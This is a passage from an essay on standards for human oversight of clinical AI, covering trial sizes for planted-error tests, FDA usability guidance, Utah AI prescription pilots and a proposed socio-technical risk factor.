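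0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The provider therefore needs 29 planted errors and no misses. If the standard allows one miss, a second term has to cover the *n* places where that miss could occur:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With 45 errors the left side is 5.2%, and with 46 it is 4.8%, so the provider needs 46. The same method gives 61 errors for two misses.

A short trial is cheap, but it fails many good tools:

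| Misses allowed | Planted errors | Chance of passing if nurses catch 95% | Chance of passing if nurses catch 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

A provider that expects its nurses to catch 95% would be unwise to choose the smallest trial. It might also be tempted to repeat a failed trial until the nurses pass. Nurses who miss exactly 10% have up to a 5% chance of passing each trial, so ten attempts would give them up to about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Clause 4 therefore requires the results of every trial.

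**The independence assumption** often fails, because some nurses are more careful than others. If one nurse sees all 29 errors, the trial measures that nurse. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors each nurse sees and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same nurse. The correction is approximate, but it shows how much the design matters. Suppose a provider plants 60 errors and *ρ* is 0.14:

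- With 30 nurses and two errors each, the trial is worth about 53 independent errors, enough to allow one miss.
- With 10 nurses and six each, it is worth about 35, so a single miss fails it.
- With 5 nurses and twelve each, it is worth about 24, and the provider can't pass even with a perfect result.

Errors can also resemble each other. If all 60 patients have the same rare heart condition, nurses will tend to catch all of the errors or none. The planted errors should therefore be real mistakes from the tool's testing, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

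A more awkward problem is that errors are rare in real work. If 2 scores in 1,000 are wrong, a nurse who sees ten patients an hour will see a wrong score about every 50 hours. A trial with 29 errors at that rate would need 14,500 cases. Planting one error in every 50 cases reduces that to 1,450, but people are better at finding things that appear more often, so the result is probably the best performance the hospital can expect. The standard should therefore require the provider to state how often errors appeared in the trial.

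For the triage tool, the provider recruits 46 nurses, and each works one five-hour session with 50 simulated patients, one of whom has a wrong score. Because each nurse sees only one error, the results need no correction for some nurses being more careful than others. If the nurses miss three of the 46 errors, they have caught 93.5%, which is above the target. The tool still fails, because nurses whose true catch rate is below 90% could easily have achieved the same result.

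The provider then interviews the three nurses and learns that all three patients took heart-slowing tablets, which made their pulse look normal. It adds a line about medication to the screen and tests again with other nurses. The provider can also use these sessions to count how often nurses downgrade patients whom the tool rightly scored as urgent, and this count needs its own pass mark.

### Why medical device trials use 15 people

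The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has long experience with this kind of testing. Its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. With 95% confidence, fifteen trials with no misses rule out only miss rates above about 18%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.181. That bound is much weaker than the 10% limit proposed here.

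The FDA chose 15 for a different purpose, to find faults in a design. If a fault affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 people encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If it affects one user in a hundred, the chance is only 14%. The guidance supports the number with a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. That study tested one piece of software with 60 people, so the evidence for 15 is fairly limited. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that IEC 62366-2, the guidance that accompanies the usability standard for medical devices, relies on the same study.

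The FDA also rejects numerical pass marks for these trials. Ed Israelski, then head of human factors at the drug company AbbVie, gives one reason in the slides *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*. Manufacturers had tried to exploit such targets by announcing that they had beaten them without explaining the remaining failures.

The slides also show that the number of people a test needs depends on the burden of proof. For tasks that do not affect safety, Israelski describes tests that assume 90% of users succeed unless the results prove otherwise. With 15 people, such a test accepts up to four failures, so a design that one in four users fail with would pass about 69% of the time. He estimates that a test that assumes the design is inadequate needs more than 50 to 80 people. Clause 4 also assumes inadequacy and requires at least 29 errors, although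 a provider that wants a good chance of passing will plan for more.

An AI standard could borrow most of the FDA's conditions for a fair trial:

- The manufacturer's own employees do not take part, with rare exceptions.
- Participants get the training that real users would get, and some time passes before the test.
- The manufacturer defines success for each task in advance.
- Observers record what people do, since people may not notice their own errors.
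- The manufacturer cannot promise extra training or a new warning as the remedy for a serious error without data showing that it works.

The last condition would prevent a common response to automation bias, which is to add a paragraph to the manual. The FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged.

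### Explanations, authority and time

Some of the FDA's methods also suit clause 5. When a task depends on understanding, the FDA recommends in its guidance asking participants neutral, open-ended questions. For example, the triage tool might explain a low score with "pulse 72, oxygen 97%, age 58". A nurse would probably answer yes to "Was the explanation clear?", but the answer to "What could make this score wrong?" would show whether the nurse knows that the tool ignores medication.

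Correct answers don't show that nurses will catch the model's mistakes, since people in earlier experiments understood a model and still overlooked its mistakes. The nurses in the main trial therefore have to see the explanation in its final form. If a provider wants to claim that the explanation itself improves safety, it also needs a second group that doesn't see one. Each group would need about 110 planted errors to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 85%. That is too much to require of every provider, but it is reasonable to require it of a provider that makes this claim.

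Clause 6 covers the hospital. Nurses must be able to override the tool without asking anyone, and managers may not set targets for how often nurses agree with it. The rota must keep each nurse at or below ten patients an hour in 95% of hours. The clause also needs a time limit for getting help. In a Utah pilot where an AI system from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That is too slow for an emergency department, where a nurse may need a doctor within five minutes.

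Training ends with an assessment on planted errors, which can identify a nurse who accepts everything but can't certify that a particular nurse is good at catching errors. A nurse who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate as high as about 26%.

### Triggers and the exchange of information

Clause 7 requires numbers that force a decision. The department sees 6,000 patients a month, so the tool produces about 12 dangerously low scores a month. On average, nurses would miss 1.2 of these if they worked as they do in quiet conditions and 7.2 if they worked as they do in crowded conditions.

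The hospital could set its trigger at five missed patients in a month. If misses occur independently, this trigger would cause a false alarm in less than 1% of months at the quiet rate and detect the change in about 84% of months at the crowded rate. This works only if the hospital finds the missed patients, for example by checking everyone with a low score who needs intensive care within 24 hours.

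Other triggers should take effect before anyone gets hurt. These could include a month in which more than 5% of hours exceed the workload limit, a 50% drop in the override rate, or a new version of the model. The clause also has to name the person who can suspend the tool, because a trigger that only starts a discussion may change nothing for months.

A small hospital with 900 patients a month would expect 0.2 misses at the quiet rate and 1.1 at the crowded rate, too few for a monthly trigger. Ten such hospitals together would have enough data, but only the provider can combine it. Clause 8 therefore requires hospitals to report patient numbers, overrides, confirmed misses and workload breaches every month. In return, the provider supplies the tested limits, the known types of error, the trial results for wrong scores and advance notice of updates.

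A document exchange is easy to fake, so the acceptance test is a drill. The provider sends a practice notice that a certain blood pressure monitor gives unreliable readings, and the hospital has two working days to identify the affected beds. Someone at the hospital must also be able to answer nurses' questions about the tool. Vatn and Myklebust argue that explaining AI decisions takes investment in people and processes as well as software.

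### Utah's acne pilot as a working specification

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot's specification is narrower and more measurable than most standards. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that human clinicians handle any drug that is not applied to the skin. The AI chooses from a limited list of treatments, and patients must be Utah residents aged 18 or over.

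These limits have legal force. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months, but "solely as outlined in the Proposal" that the company submitted. If the company prescribed for another condition, it would lose that protection. The state also makes clear in the agreement that it does not endorse the technology.

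Physicians' oversight decreases in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
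| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

Becker's Hospital Review reported that the last sample is weekly. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

This is a good model for clauses 2, 6 and 7 because an official can check every number, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be enough for a cream with a long safety record, but it wouldn't be for a heart drug.

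The last stage is good at finding problems that patients notice, because physicians review every side effect. Other mistakes could go undetected for longer. If the company issued 300 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, the sample of 30 would include a wrong one in only about a quarter of months.

Agreement is also a doubtful measure of safety, because the physicians review a prescription the AI has already written, and some of their agreement may be automation bias. The company could test for this by having physicians prescribe for some patients before they see the AI's choice, or by planting wrong prescriptions in the review queue. Neither ABC News nor KSL reports such a test, or any limit on how many prescriptions a physician may approve in an hour.

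Two other Utah pilots show how hard it is to choose a threshold. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a system that reaches 99% is either handling unusually clear cases or being checked by reviewers who have stopped objecting.

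The Doctronic pilot had no agreed trigger for stopping. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the board's letter. The pilot continued, and the state later removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation. Numerical triggers could have set in advance which results would end the trial, though they would not have settled whether AI should renew prescriptions at all.

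### Could one number represent the human side?

Clauses 3 to 6 take work, so a single factor in the risk calculation would be attractive. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose one. They start from a definition of risk that dates from 1981, in which an analyst lists accident scenarios (*s*), their likelihoods (*f*) and their consequences (*c*). In a targeted review of standards and research, they found no risk formula with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisations work together. They therefore add a "socio-technical alignment" variable, STA:

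R = STA × {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. Values below 1 mean that the operators, the AI and the organisation work well together, which reduces the risk, and values above 1 mean that they work badly together, which increases it.

The analyst derives STA from three scores. The technical score reflects how well the system or its developers communicate its task and limits. The human score covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1. If a hospital estimated 0.6 missed patients per 1,000 and gave itself an STA of 0.5, its estimate would fall to 0.3. An STA of 1.8 would raise it to 1.08.

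Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the idea with ships that refuel with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. A second design adds one component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data. The usual calculation gives this design a lower risk because the AI misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the added components could also increase the risk, for example if operators do not understand the monitor or do not know what to do when it contradicts the AI.

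The warning is useful, but the variable is far from ready for a standard. The comparison was qualitative and produced no STA value for either design. Flehmig and colleagues say the comparison was not sufficient for formal validation, and they leave open how to measure the three scores and how to weight them.

In the triage example, if the hospital takes the quiet department as its baseline, with an STA of 1, the formula can at most double the risk in the crowded one, but the real increase is sixfold. The formula also multiplies the risk of every scenario by the same factor, although overwork matters most when the tool is wrong and only the nurse can notice. A hospital that has measured its nurses' catch rate can put it directly into the likelihood of those scenarios. Applying STA as well could then count the same weakness twice. The three scores would still make a good checklist for the task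 analysis.

### Cost, false precision and changing models

The triage trial uses 230 hours of nurses' time, or €13,800 at €60 an hour. Staff to run the sessions and write the cases might cost several times as much. For comparison, a department with 200 patients a day would miss 73 more patients a year at the crowded rate than at the quiet one. A trial is clearly worth the money for this tool, though it would be excessive for one that sorts film reviews.

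The FDA already has a way to separate such cases. In May 2026 it published final guidance on when manufacturers should submit human factors data, and it has applied that guidance since 1 August, according to an FDA (2026) presentation. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes three categories. A new device with no critical tasks needs only a written justification. If there are critical tasks, whether to submit test data depends on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. An AI standard could use a similar flowchart to exempt low-risk products from the full trial.

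A more serious objection is that a pass mark gives false precision. Nothing in human factors research makes 90% the right figure, and a trial with frequent errors and simulated patients will not predict performance on a real shift. The FDA has reason to distrust pass marks, but without one, a provider can observe ten misses, describe their causes and still sell the product. It is better to require both a pass mark and an analysis of every miss. The data sheet should also give "1 miss in 46 planted errors" instead of "98% effective", so that buyers can see how small the trial was.

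The third objection is that a model may change every month, while a trial takes months to organise, so repeating the whole trial for each version would be impractical. Providers can first run the new version on a fixed set of past cases, without any nurses, and compare its errors with the old version's. If the new errors are a subset of the old ones, the earlier trial's results are still useful to the hospital. If there are new kinds of error, the provider tests nurses on those alone. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, a test of a modified device can likewise cover only the tasks that the change affects.

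In the FDA's flowchart, what a provider must submit for a change to an existing device depends on whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. A retrained triage model could look the same to the nurse and leave all six unchanged, so the provider might only have to submit a summary, even if the model's mistakes had become much harder to spot. An AI standard should therefore add a rule that a change in the kinds of error a model makes counts as a change that affects users.

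### Which clauses suit which standard?

The table divides each clause between the two kinds of standard.

| Clause | Cross-sector standard | Sector standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason for using AI | The duty to compare options | The measure of harm and realistic alternatives |
| 2. Operating context | The list of conditions to state | Permitted ranges |
| 3. Task analysis | Almost everything | Typical tasks and times |
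| 4. Tests with users | Trial design, statistics and reporting | Pass mark, workload and types of error |
| 5. Explanations | Open questions, and the link to clause 4 | What readers in that job need to know |
| 6. Human overseers | The right to override and an assessed training course | Time per case, staffing and response times |
| 7. Monitoring | The duty to set triggers and show what they detect | Events to count and thresholds |
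| 8. Information | Almost everything, including a common data sheet | Extra items, such as patient safety reports |

The cross-sector standard should include default values, such as the 90% catch rate, for sectors without detailed standards of their own, such as recruitment and benefits administration. Providers should be allowed to depart from a default only if they publish their reasons. A default will be wrong for some products, but it would give the benefits office a figure to enforce from the first day, and an industry that dislikes the figure would have a reason to write its own standard.
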